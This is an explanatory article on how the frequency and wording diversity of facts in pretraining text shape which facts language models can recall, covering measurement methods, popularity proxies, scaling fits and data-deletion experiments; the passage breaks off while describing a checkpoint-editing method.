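# How Pretraining Frequency and Data Diversity Determine Which Facts a Language Model Reliably Knows

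## How a language model comes to hold facts, and how this is measured

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A language model can complete "The capital of France is" and answer many quiz questions without looking anything up. It learns these facts from its training text, mostly during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict a very large body of writing. That writing mentions some things millions of times and others once. Researchers study how two properties of the text affect which facts a model can later supply: frequency, which is how often a fact or the things it concerns appear, and data diversity, which is the number of different ways the text states the fact. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues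 (2019) prompted much of this work with *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, in which they asked whether a trained model could replace a database.

### How one sentence changes the parameters

A model handles text as a string of tokens: common words, pieces of rarer words, punctuation marks. Its response to a given string depends on its parameters, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers inside it, which usually start out random. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

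p(w₁, …, w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁, …, w_N₋₁)

Pretraining changes the parameters so that this product rises for the training text.

When a model trains on the sentence "Dante was born in Florence", it uses "Dante was born in" to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. In this example, "Florence" is a single token and gets a probability of 0.02, while "Rome" gets 0.10. Because the next token in the text is "Florence", the loss (the measure of error) at this position is −ln 0.02, or about 3.9; a probability of 1 would give a loss of 0. The training program uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each parameter lowers the loss, then moves every parameter slightly in that direction. This pushes the score of "Florence" up with a strength of 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, and pushes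 every other token's score down with a strength equal to its probability, which is 0.10 for "Rome". After the update, the probability of "Florence" might be 0.03. Further sentences about Dante's birthplace raise it again, and the upward push weakens as the probability approaches 1.

Training spreads the change over parameters that the model also uses for all other sentences, so the model contains no entry reading "Dante: Florence". This prediction trains the model to produce "Florence" after words about Dante, but not "Dante" after words about Florence.

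Each training step averages over a batch of text, so one sentence is a tiny part of it. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained a set of small models on English Wikipedia for research on factual knowledge. Each step covered about 32,600 tokens, so a six-token sentence made up less than one five-thousandth of it, and a single pass through the 3.6 billion tokens took about 110,000 steps. An exposure to a fact occurs each time a text stating it enters a training step. If ten passages state the fact, the exposures are on average 11,000 steps apart, and every step in between adjusts the same parameters to fit other text. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, state that the expected update from a fact is proportional to its share of the corpus, and that updates for rare facts are sparse, erratic and easily overwritten.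 This gives reason to expect that frequency matters, but experiments are needed to show how much, and whether ten different wordings teach a fact better than ten copies of one.

### What counts as a fact

Most studies treat a fact as a statement with a subject, a relation and an object. Petroni and colleagues give the example (Dante, born-in, Florence). The subject and usually the object are entities, meaning people, places, organisations, works or other named things. Heinzerling and Inui (2020), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases*, add the practical criterion that a concise sentence can express the fact.

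The triple is popular because it makes testing easy. Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia, holds a huge number of facts in this form, and a template such as "[subject] was born in [object]" turns each into a test item. But the format is a little too simple. In the data that Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) used in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, the accepted answers to "In what city was the poet Dante born?" are Florence, City of Florence and Italy, which is not a city. Many statements in encyclopedias also don't express a single clear relation. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, therefore take facts from running text and require only an ordered pair of entities, with the subject being whichever appears first.

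### The long tail

In a long text, the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. This is Zipf's law, named after George Kingsley Zipf, though *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (2018) credits an earlier observation to the stenographer Jean-Baptiste Estoup. It is a power law, meaning that a word's count falls as a fixed power of its rank. Badhe and colleagues describe the spread of information in web text as approximately a power law too. The table below applies the simplest version to an invented corpus that mentions one million entities.

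| Rank of entity | Mentions | Share of all mentions down to this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 7% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 10% |
| 3 | 333,333 | 13% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 10 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 100% |

The thousand most-mentioned entities account for half of all mentions in the corpus. The 900,000 entities ranked below 100,000 make up nine tenths of the distinct entities, but each has fewer than ten mentions. A given fact about an entity appears less often than the entity's name, since of ten passages that name an obscure painter, perhaps one gives her birthplace.

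Researchers have long proposed competing explanations for why text has this shape. The review *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems* (2024) describes one family of explanations, which assumes that a writer repeats an earlier word with a probability proportional to how often it has already occurred, so common words become more common. Something similar may happen with entities on the web, where people write about the same things as others and quote and copy what others have written.

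The long tail consists of facts that each appear only a few times in the training data. Badhe and colleagues find no agreed boundary for it in the literature, so a fact that counts as rare in one study can count as ordinary in another. They also extend the term to little-documented languages, specialist fields and poorly digitised history.

### Four things that "the model knows it" can mean

Calderon and colleagues use the example of the band Oasis playing their first gig at the Boardwalk club. We can consider four tests of a model whose training text included an encyclopedia article stating this fact.

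- Given the opening of the article, the model continues it word for word. This is verbatim memorisation.
- Given the article up to the words "played their first gig at", the model produces "the Boardwalk club". It has the fact, at least in the setting in which it learned it.
- Given only the question "Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club?", the model answers "Oasis".
- Given the same question with four bands to choose from, the model picks Oasis.

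A model could easily fail to recite the article, complete the sentence correctly, answer the bare question with another Manchester band, and then choose Oasis from the list. An examiner who used only the bare question would record a miss, just as they would for a model whose training text never mentioned the club. A model may also recite a passage and still fail a plain question about its content, so success at recitation is weak evidence that it will pass the other tests.

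The most important distinction is between the two middle tests. A fact is stored if the model's parameters hold it, which the model shows by reproducing the fact in a context like the one where it learned it. A fact is extractable if the model can give it in answer to a question worded differently from the training text. Calderon and colleagues call these facts "encoded" and "known". They collect eight answers to each question, and the model passes the question if more than half of the gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two items, completing the source text (cut off just before the object) or answering a question placed after that same text. A fact counts as known if the model passes all four differently worded questions, two asking for the object and two for the subject.

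Part of any gap between the two figures arises because passing any of two questions is much easier than passing all of four. If a model had an independent 90 per cent chance of passing each question, 99 per cent of facts would count as encoded and 66 per cent as known, even though the questions were equally difficult. Questions about the same fact are not independent, so the true distortion is smaller, but comparisons within a single question type are safer.

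Asking a model a question without giving it any documents is called closed-book question answering. The term comes from Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), whose *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* compares it to an exam without books. The open-book alternative is retrieval, in which a system fetches documents and places them in the prompt. Many current models can also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which is commonly called thinking. Calderon and colleagues turn thinking off when they test whether a model stores a fact, because the model might infer an answer that it does not store. They run the closed-book questions both with and without thinking.

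A model can answer a question correctly by luck, without knowing the fact. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) points out that a person's nationality can often be guessed from their name, and that "red" is a reasonable guess for any question about colour. Heinzerling and Inui describe a subtler case, generic association, in which the model links Dante with Florence but ignores the relation in the question. Such a model correctly answers "Florence" when asked where Dante was born, but gives the same answer when asked where he died, which was Ravenna. To detect this, they propose testing pairs of facts that share a subject but differ in the object. On multiple-choice tests with four options, random guessing is also right a quarter of the time, and a model may favour the most famous option, a bias that *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) investigates.

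A model can also be marked wrong on a fact it knows. Petroni and colleagues treat the score from one fixed template as a lower bound, since another wording might have produced the right answer. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019) searches for better wordings for the same reason. Marking by exact match also counts some correct answers as errors. Roberts and colleagues found that it rejected "April 15th" where the key had "April 15". Newer tests often handle such variants by using a second language model as the marker.

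### Four ways to count, and what they leave out

Ideally one would count exposures to the fact itself. No one can do this for trillions of tokens, and researchers count something nearby.

**Entity mentions** are the most direct substitute. A plain search for the name is fast, but Gottesman and colleagues show how it can miscount. "Buffalo" may mean a city, an American football team or an animal, and an article on the team will often call it "the Bills" or "the team". Adding aliases to the search catches more true mentions and more false ones. Entity-linking software does better because it uses the surrounding text to decide which Buffalo a passage means, but it requires considerable computation. Even a perfect count of Dante's mentions would not show how many of them include anything about his birth.

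**Co-occurrence** is a closer measure of how often the training text states a fact. Kandpal and colleagues count the documents that contain both subject and object, because a text that names both Dante and Florence will often state how they are connected. But a page on Dante's exile names both and may never mention his birth. Kandpal and colleagues read a sample of 300 matched documents and found that a third contained enough information to answer the question. A long document may also mention the two entities many pages apart. Gottesman and colleagues exclude these distant pairings by counting chunks, the shorter stretches of text that the model processes as a unit.

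**Page views** of the subject's Wikipedia article serve as a measure of popularity when the training text is secret or too large to search. *When Not to Trust Language Models* used them because they are easy to collect and because nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the training data of GPT-3, its 2020 model. Page views record what people look up, which may differ from what people write about, and they don't cover the fact's relation or object. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, compared them with name counts in an open corpus of 7.4 trillion tokens. The rank correlation, where 1 means identical order and 0 no relation, was 0.76 over all their entities and 0.10 among the rarest. The sample included only the most and least frequent entities, which inflates the overall correlation, and the rarest entities differ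 so little in frequency that they would be hard to rank by any measure. Page views seem usable for separating famous entities from obscure ones, but poor for ranking the obscure ones.

**General word frequency**, the crudest of the four measures, is how common a name is in some sample of the language, whether or not the model trained on that sample. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) takes these counts from 200,000 Wikipedia articles, about 100 million tokens. A sample of that size usually won't contain a name that occurs once in a billion tokens, so the measure can't distinguish between very rare names, and it also has the Buffalo problem.

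None of the four accounts for diversity. A birthplace gets the same count whether one sentence stating it is copied to fifty websites or fifty authors state it in their own words.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Researchers can compare a model's accuracy on real facts with how often those facts appear in the ordinary text of its training corpus. This shows whether accuracy rises with frequency, but it can't rule out that questions about rare things are harder for some other reason. Removing documents from the corpus and retraining the model tests this directly, because the questions stay the same and only the model's exposure to the facts changes. Each test requires a whole new training run, which keeps such experiments to modest sizes.

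Researchers have the most control when they use invented facts. If they write biographies of people who never existed, they can decide how many times each birthplace appears and in how many wordings, and the model cannot have learned these facts elsewhere. However, models trained on such uniform text may not behave like those trained on the web. Researchers can also test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, to see whether the model never learned a fact or learned it and then forgot it.

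Other researchers examine the numbers a model computes while producing an answer. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), for instance, studies when during training a linear formula begins to map a model's internal representation of a fact's subject to that of its object. Such evidence can reveal structure that is not visible in the answers, but finding a pattern inside a model does not prove that the model uses it. Theorists study capacity, the amount of factual information a model can hold, usually measured in bits per parameter, to work out what must be left out when there are more facts than the model can store. Their conclusions depend on the accuracy of their assumptions about how models store information.

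The training text and parameters of the largest commercial models are not public. Researchers can ask these models questions and sort the results by the page views of each question's subject. They can then see whether patterns found in small, open models also hold in these models, but they can't trace a particular failure to a particular gap in the training data.

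## Accuracy compared with counts in the training data

Kandpal and colleagues were among the first to compare models' accuracy with counts from entire pretraining corpora. Many later researchers have used page views or other proxies instead, which limits what they can conclude.

### Counting documents that name both entities

Kandpal and colleagues ran the entity linker DBpedia Spotlight over five collections of text: the Pile, the English part of ROOTS, C4, OpenWebText and Wikipedia. Processing the 2.1 terabytes took about three weeks on a 128-core machine. For each entity, the program stored a list of the documents that mention it. It could then count the documents that mention both Dante and Florence by comparing their two lists.

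The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and Natural Questions, a collection of real Google search queries. The researchers ran an entity linker on each question together with its accepted answers. They took the most common entity among the answers as the answer entity, and paired it with the entity in the question that shared the most documents with it. This choice raises the counts slightly. They dropped questions where the linker found no entity in the question or none in the answers. They also dropped questions with a count of zero, which they attributed to linking errors, so their results don't cover facts that the corpus never states.

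A third of the hand-checked documents contained enough to answer the question, another 27% contained something relevant, and the other 40% were no help. One question asks which New York building, the tallest brick building in the world in 1930, a certain architect designed. A document that names the Chrysler Building's architect but not its height record would be relevant but not enough to answer it. A count of 1,000 "relevant documents" may therefore include about 330 that state the fact. This matters little for comparisons across factors of ten, as long as the share is similar for rare and common pairs. The share may differ, though, because two famous names probably appear together by chance more often than two obscure ones.

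They then tested two families of models with public training data: GPT-Neo (125 million to 20 billion parameters, trained on the Pile) and BLOOM (560 million to 176 billion, trained on ROOTS). Each prompt contained four solved questions followed by the test question, and the answer had to match an accepted one exactly. They grouped the questions by document count, with each group spanning a factor of ten, and computed each group's accuracy.

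The largest BLOOM model correctly answered 25% of TriviaQA questions with about ten relevant documents in the training data, and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. Accuracy rose by roughly ten percentage points for every tenfold increase in documents, so going from 10 to 100 helped about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. GPT-Neo models showed the same trend, and both model families showed it on Natural Questions as well. Model size also had a large effect. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest. Most TriviaQA questions have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so the test includes few very rare facts.

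### Are questions about rare things just harder?

A model might do well on common facts only because it favours famous names. To check this, Kandpal and colleagues also counted documents that mention the question entity alone and documents that mention the answer entity alone. Both counts predicted accuracy over the whole set of questions, but neither did among questions where the two entities shared fewer than five documents. If fame were enough, a question about a famous poet and a famous city that rarely appear together should still be easier than one about two obscure names. The single counts seem to predict accuracy overall only because common entities appear alongside other entities more often. However, accuracy is low for pairs that share so few documents, which leaves less variation for any count to explain.

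Kandpal and colleagues also compared the models with people. Five annotators had answered some of the Natural Questions with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the researchers could score one annotator's answers against the other four's. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, where the models did worst. The researchers suggest that questions about rare things tend to ask for simple facts, and that Wikipedia articles about them are shorter and easier to search.

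This makes it unlikely that the rare questions are badly worded or have disputed answers. However, the annotators could look for the answer in a text, while the models had to answer from their parameters. A fact can be easy to find on a page and still be hard to learn, for example if it is an arbitrary date or an unusual name. The researchers therefore retrained a model after removing relevant documents, and its accuracy fell on the questions for which many had been removed.

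### Why adding another web corpus helps little

Kandpal and colleagues found that the five collections cover nearly the same facts in nearly the same proportions, so collecting more text may improve coverage of rare facts less than expected. They ranked the TriviaQA questions by the number of relevant documents in each collection and compared the rankings. The rank correlations ran from 0.87, for Wikipedia paired with either the Pile or ROOTS, to 0.97, for ROOTS paired with either the Pile or C4.

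Suppose a corpus has 10 documents about an obscure fact and 100,000 about a famous one, and we add a second corpus of the same size and similar content. The counts become about 20 and 200,000. The obscure fact still appears in far fewer documents, and doubling its count would raise accuracy on it by about three percentage points if the BLOOM trend of ten points per tenfold increase applies. Five times as much text would raise it by about seven. These estimates assume that the accuracy difference between questions with different counts also predicts what would happen if the count for a single question rose.

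Kandpal and colleagues argue that more diverse sources would bring little benefit either. The evidence for this is weaker, because all five collections consist mainly of general English text. The correlations were also measured on trivia questions, which people write about things they expect others to have heard of. The relative frequency of facts could be quite different in a collection of local archives or specialist manuals.

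### A straight line to a quintillion parameters

The other obvious remedy is a bigger model. Kandpal and colleagues took the Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents and plotted BLOOM's accuracy against the logarithm of its size N. A straight line fitted very well:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀ N

The R² was 0.98, meaning that the line accounts for 98% of the variation in accuracy between the models. They then extended the line to estimate how large a model would have to be to match people, or a strong system built specifically for answering questions. Their introduction gives one quadrillion parameters (10¹⁵), while their section on model size gives more than one quintillion (10¹⁸). They don't explain the difference. It may reflect different test settings, since the required size varies with the model family and the set of questions, according to an appendix.

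Both figures are uncertain. The BLOOM models span a factor of about 300 in size, or two and a half powers of ten, and reaching 10¹⁸ requires extrapolating almost seven more. Because the size appears inside a logarithm, a small error in the slope b produces a very large error in N, even when the line fits the observed range well. In a hypothetical case where accuracy has to rise by 40 points, the model must grow by a factor of about 5 million if the slope is 6 points per tenfold increase in size, but by about 500,000 if the slope is 7 points.

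A straight line may also be the wrong shape, since accuracy can't rise above 100%. For a group of similarly obscure facts, accuracy may follow an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat while models are too small, then steep, then flat again. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) provides evidence for this from 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The questions fall into seven tiers of obscurity. Average accuracy over the tiers again follows a straight line, with an R² of 0.91 and a gain of about 16 points per tenfold increase in size. But the slope is 7 points in the easiest tier, 30 in the fourth and only 2 in the hardest. Li argues that each tier has its own S-curve centred on a different model size, and that the average of the seven curves looks straight.

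If so, anyone who tests a hard tier only on small models will see a nearly flat line and predict that answering those questions would take an absurdly large model. BLOOM's accuracy on rare questions may have been on the early part of such a curve. Li's evidence is somewhat circular because the tiers come from the models themselves. Li assigned each question to a tier based on the smallest of six reference models that answered it correctly, and removed the roughly 15% of questions that a larger model missed after a smaller one got them right. This procedure builds in some of the staggering. The work is also a single-author preprint from a company, Pine AI.

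Across 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, Li found that accuracy at a fixed size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Li was checking whether better training raises accuracy without more parameters, which would make any forecast based on size too pessimistic.

### Popularity in place of counts

The first large studies to use popularity instead of counts date from 2022 and 2023. The models they tested are now several generations old, so their figures are mainly of historical interest.

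*When Not to Trust Language Models* introduced PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions. The researchers used templates to turn random Wikidata triples into questions, because existing question sets mostly concern famous subjects. The triples cover 16 relations, such as occupation, director and country. GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo answered 25% correctly.

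The correlation between the logarithm of the subject's page views and a correct answer ranged from about 0.1 for a small GPT-Neo model to about 0.4 for the best version of GPT-3. These correlations look weaker than the BLOOM results because they are based on single right-or-wrong answers, while each point on the BLOOM curve averages at least 500 questions, which smooths out most of the other things that make a question easy or hard. The effect of popularity also depended on the relation being asked about. Accuracy rose with popularity for questions about a film's director, but it was high and showed no trend for questions about a subject's country, probably because the country can often be guessed from the name. Guessable relations like this weaken the overall correlation.

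In their most influential result, the researchers concluded that larger models improve mostly on popular facts. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-Neo models with 6 and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and GPT-3 scored 19%. This seems to contradict Kandpal and colleagues, who found steady improvement on rare facts. But the two studies define rarity differently, and going from 6 to 20 billion parameters is only about a threefold increase. The researchers also put 15 solved examples in each GPT-Neo prompt but none in GPT-3's, to save money, and GPT-3 might have scored higher with them. And if accuracy on obscure facts follows an S-curve, we would expect it to be nearly flat among models that are still too small.

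In *Head-to-Tail*, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) sorted entities by popularity and split the list into three groups, each with a third of the total popularity. They measured popularity by votes or views where they could, and otherwise by the number of facts or works recorded for the entity. In the film database IMDb, the "head" contained 767 titles, the "torso" 4,113 and the "tail" more than 7.5 million. They wrote 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general knowledge, with equal numbers from each group, and tested 16 models. The prompt gave models the option of answering "unsure". ChatGPT marked the answers, and agreed with human markers on 98% of a sample of 840.

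| Model | Result | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Correct | 40.3% | 33.4% | 19.0% |
| GPT-4 | Wrong | 23.3% | 19.7% | 15.9% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Correct | 16.2% | 13.2% | 6.1% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | Wrong | 30.3% | 33.0% | 38.6% |

In the remaining cases the model answered "unsure" or gave no answer. Both models gave fewer correct answers about less popular entities. GPT-4 also gave fewer wrong answers about them because it more often declined to answer, while Llama 2 gave more wrong answers. Counting only correct answers would not show this difference.

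Accuracy on the most popular entities varies widely between subject areas. GPT-4 correctly answered 59.3% of questions about the most popular films and people in film, but only 15.8% about the most popular academic entities. A leading conference or scholar may have much less written about it than a moderately successful film. Even within a subject, accuracy did not always rise with popularity. GPT-4 did slightly better on books of middling popularity ("torso") than on the most popular ones ("head"). When Sun and colleagues sorted general-knowledge questions by the popularity of the relation instead of the entity, they found no consistent effect. One reason they suggest is that rare relations often describe famous entities.

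They also found that the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model did no better than the 33-billion one (17.8% against 18.2%), and concluded that data matters more than size once a model is large enough. One pair of models is weak evidence for that, and the trend across Li's 93 models suggests the opposite.

All these results depend on how well popularity stands in for frequency. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* reports a rank correlation of only 0.35 between page views and how often a name occurs in a sample of Wikipedia text. In the corpus that Mozafari and colleagues counted, the correlation was 0.41 among the most-mentioned entities. But *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* finds a mean rank correlation of 0.70, across 22 models, between page views and the average probability that models assign to the tokens of an entity's name, so page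 views clearly carry some information about what models have learned. Random error in a stand-in usually weakens a correlation, so popularity studies may understate the effect of frequency. However, popular entities can also have other advantages, such as being described in more varied wording, which could inflate the effect.

Counting how often an entity appears in training data requires deciding which of its names to count. In *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models the same questions with different names for the subject. Pythia-12B correctly gave David Guetta's occupation as DJ, but answered "actor" when the question used his pseudonym, Jack Back. When the researchers added alternative names to PopQA, almost 24% of paired questions went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Alternative names and abbreviations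 caused more changes than small differences in spelling. For models with public training data, the researchers could count each name separately. Accuracy rose with the frequency of the name used in the question, and often rose further with the entity's total frequency under all its names. Text that calls him Jack Back therefore seems to help with questions that call him David Guetta, but less than text that uses his usual name.

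Results for more recent models are less uniform. *Beyond Questions* (2026) measures an entity's popularity by the number of statements Wikidata holds about it, and reports recall, the share of known facts that a model supplies. From the least to the most popular entities, recall rose from 0.35 to 0.47 for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 0.34 to 0.47 for GPT-5.4. Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed at about 0.09 throughout, which left little room for an effect of popularity to show.

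### One formula for size and frequency

Most of this work treats model size and frequency separately. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined them in a single formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and collected more than 8,900 references. The topics ranged in breadth from education to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". They used the number of works on each topic in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research, as a proxy for how much of the training text is about that topic.

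An automated service, SourceVerify, compared each reference's title, authors, year, venue and identifier with real publications. Any detail that contradicted the publication record counted against the reference's authenticity. A language model judged whether the work was relevant to the topic, and the final score, from 0 to 1, was authenticity multiplied by relevance. The first author co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four authors compared its ratings with those of human reviewers. The ratings matched in 94.4% of cases, and the service never rated a fabricated reference as real.

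They fitted the formula to 16 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters:

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀ P + 0.46 × log₁₀ S − 5.19), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

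Consider a model with 405 billion parameters and the topic of climate change, which has about 1.22 million works. The logarithms are 2.61 and 6.09, so z = 3.86 + 2.80 − 5.19 = 1.47, and the predicted quality is 0.81. For the rural dropout topic, which has 32 works, the second term shrinks to 0.69. Then z = −0.64 and the predicted quality is 0.35. The same calculation for smaller models gives:

| Parameters | Climate change | School dropout prevention in rural areas |
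|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70 billion | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.35 |

According to the formula, a tenfold increase in model size adds 1.48 to z, the same gain as multiplying a topic's number of works by about 1,600. A 70-billion-parameter model reaches a quality of 0.5 on topics with about 220,000 works, while a 405-billion-parameter model reaches it on topics with about 800. Increasing model size therefore mostly improves quality on less common topics, and has less effect on topics that already score well.

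DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on the rural dropout topic. Extrapolating from the formula, Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the second topic. The rounded constants above give about 33 trillion. Changing the first constant by one standard error, with the others fixed, gives 18 or 66 trillion. These estimates are much lower than a quintillion, but they concern a different task and have the same weakness.

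Model size alone explains 42% of the variation across the 384 combinations of model and topic, and adding topic count raises this to 60%. According to the paper's abstract, the figure rises to between 74% and 94% within individual families of models. These higher figures appear to come from straight-line fits of quality against model size, with only three to six models per family. A line through three points often fits well by chance, so the two sets of figures are hard to compare. Families do differ at the same size, however. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.32, while Qwen3 8B, with its thinking mode off, averaged 0.05.

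### Signal and noise

Smith and colleagues explain the formula with superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. We can picture each concept i as an arrow vᵢ. In a space with N dimensions, at most N arrows can all be at right angles to one another, so if there are more concepts than dimensions, some arrows must overlap. Looking up a concept then returns its own signal plus some interference from the others:

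readout = ⟨vᵢ, vᵢ⟩ + Σⱼ ⟨vᵢ, vⱼ⟩, with the sum over all j other than i

The angle brackets measure how closely two arrows point in the same direction. The noise is the typical overlap between arrows in random directions, which is about 1/√N in N dimensions, or 0.01 with 10,000 dimensions and 0.001 with a million. The signal s grows with the concept's frequency f in the training text, and Smith and colleagues assume that it follows a power law, s = fᵇ. The model recalls the concept if the signal exceeds the noise.

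They also assume that the usable number of dimensions grows as a power of the parameter count, N ∝ Pᶜ. The logarithm of the signal-to-noise ratio is then

b × log f + (c/2) × log P + constant

If the frequency of a concept is a power of the number of works on its topic, this has the same form as the expression inside the sigmoid. More training text raises the signal and more parameters lower the noise, so either can bring a concept above the threshold.

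The account is plausible, but the data can't confirm it. The fit determines only combinations of the exponents, so it can't test any of the three power laws separately. Smith and colleagues chose the sigmoid because it keeps scores between 0 and 1, and they acknowledge that their theory does not imply this particular function. Other mechanisms could produce a similar curve. Li, for instance, proposes that each model has limited storage and holds only the facts that appear more often than some cutoff, which falls as the model grows.

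Both accounts predict that larger models should recall more obscure works, and Smith and colleagues tested this with citation counts. The papers recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations for Llama 3.1 8B and 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Across ten models, the rank correlation between size and median citations was −0.79. Below the threshold, the models repeated familiar material. For example, eight of the nine political science references from the smallest Llama model were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years.

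The count of works on a topic is a much looser measure than the co-occurrence counts of Kandpal and colleagues. The training data was not available to check, and the number of works reflects both how much text there is about a topic and how many works a model can choose from. On climate change, a model can list ten of the most famous papers out of more than a million, while ten correct references on rural dropout prevention would be almost a third of the works in the catalogue on that topic. A model could therefore score better on the broad topic even if it remembered the average paper in both fields equally well. A real reference is also less likely to count as relevant when the topic is narrow.

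Newer and larger models often have better training data, so the effect of model size is not isolated either. The 384 data points come from only 16 models and 24 topics, so they are less independent than the reported standard errors require.

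## Changing the training data to test for cause

Rare facts may be harder to learn for reasons other than frequency. An obscure person's birthplace, for instance, may appear in only one wording, in a table or a badly scanned directory. To separate the effect of frequency from these other differences, researchers change the training text and check whether the model's answers to the same questions change.

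### Deleting the documents and training again

Kandpal and colleagues trained two models with 4.8 billion parameters each. They trained the baseline on one pass through C4. For the other, they sampled 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency group, deleted every document that named both the question entity and the answer entity (about 30% of C4), and trained on what remained. They compared the two models on the sampled questions only.

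The retrained model did much worse on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions with few, the gap was small because the baseline model had mostly failed on them too, and a model that gets 5% of the rarest questions right can drop by at most five points. With 100 questions per group, chance alone can also shift a group's accuracy by several points. The result is good evidence that models need the documents to answer questions about common facts, but weak evidence on whether ten documents are better than none. Kandpal and colleagues also deleted all the documents for each question, whereas cutting 10,000 documents to 1,000 would have tested the slope of their curve more directly.

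The smaller corpus is also a problem because the retrained model took 30% fewer training steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers tried to account for this by scoring only the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a weaker model would do worse on those questions too. If the model lost a tenth of its correct answers in every group because of the shorter run, the loss would be largest for common facts, because the baseline got more of them right. This would produce the pattern they found, though probably a weaker version of it. To rule this out, they would have needed a third model, trained after deleting 30% of C4 at random.

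### A control for the lost text

Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) included a control of this kind in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They took a 572-million-parameter model trained on English and continued its training on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text. They made several versions of the Persian text, each changed differently, and trained one model on each.

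The researchers tested the models on 500 facts, such as Albert Einstein's place of death. Each model chose between the correct answer and four similar but wrong ones, such as other cities where the person might have died. Random guessing would score 20%, and the English model scored 26% in Persian before it was trained on any Persian text.

| Change to the Persian text | Reduction in text | Accuracy in Persian |
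|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.6% |
| Random sentences removed, none naming a tested subject or object | 7.8% | 47.2% |
| Sentences naming both subject and object removed | 0.6% | 40.0% |
| All sentences naming the subject removed | 8.5% | 32.4% |
| Sentences naming the subject replaced with neutral ones | 8.1% | 28.0% |

Removing about 8% of the text at random made no measurable difference, but removing a similar amount about the tested subjects lowered the score by 14 points. Kandpal and colleagues removed a much larger share, so their shorter training run may still have lowered scores somewhat. But the comparison makes it less likely that training on less text overall explains most of their result.

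Sentences that name both subject and object make up only 0.6% of the Persian text, but removing them accounts for almost half of the 14-point drop. Oji and colleagues suggest that the model learns much of the rest from links across sentences. If a sentence about Einstein moving to America is followed by "He died in Princeton", neither sentence names both Einstein and Princeton, so a filter that checks one sentence at a time keeps both.

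The neutral sentences contained the subject's name but not the facts. Accuracy was lower with these sentences than with no mention of the subject, so seeing the name alone did not help. The researchers suggest that the model may have formed a shallow Persian representation of the name that interfered with what it had learned in English, or that the repetitive sentences lowered the quality of the training text.

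The model could still draw on its English training. With every Persian mention of the subject removed, it answered 40% of the questions correctly in Persian when it knew the answer in English, and 24% when it did not. With the full Persian text, it correctly answered in Persian 60% of the questions it could answer in English. English documents about a fact therefore help much less with questions in Persian than with questions in English, at least for a small model and two languages with different scripts, which complicates the idea of a single count for each fact.

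### Editing the text between two checkpoints

Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, describe a cheaper method than training a model from scratch. They demonstrate it on the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published its checkpoints and training data. The method has three steps:

- Choose test items on which the model's behaviour changes at a particular checkpoint.
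- Find the documents thought to cause the change in the batch of text just before that checkpoint.
- Alter those documents, return to the previous checkpoint and repeat that stretch of training.

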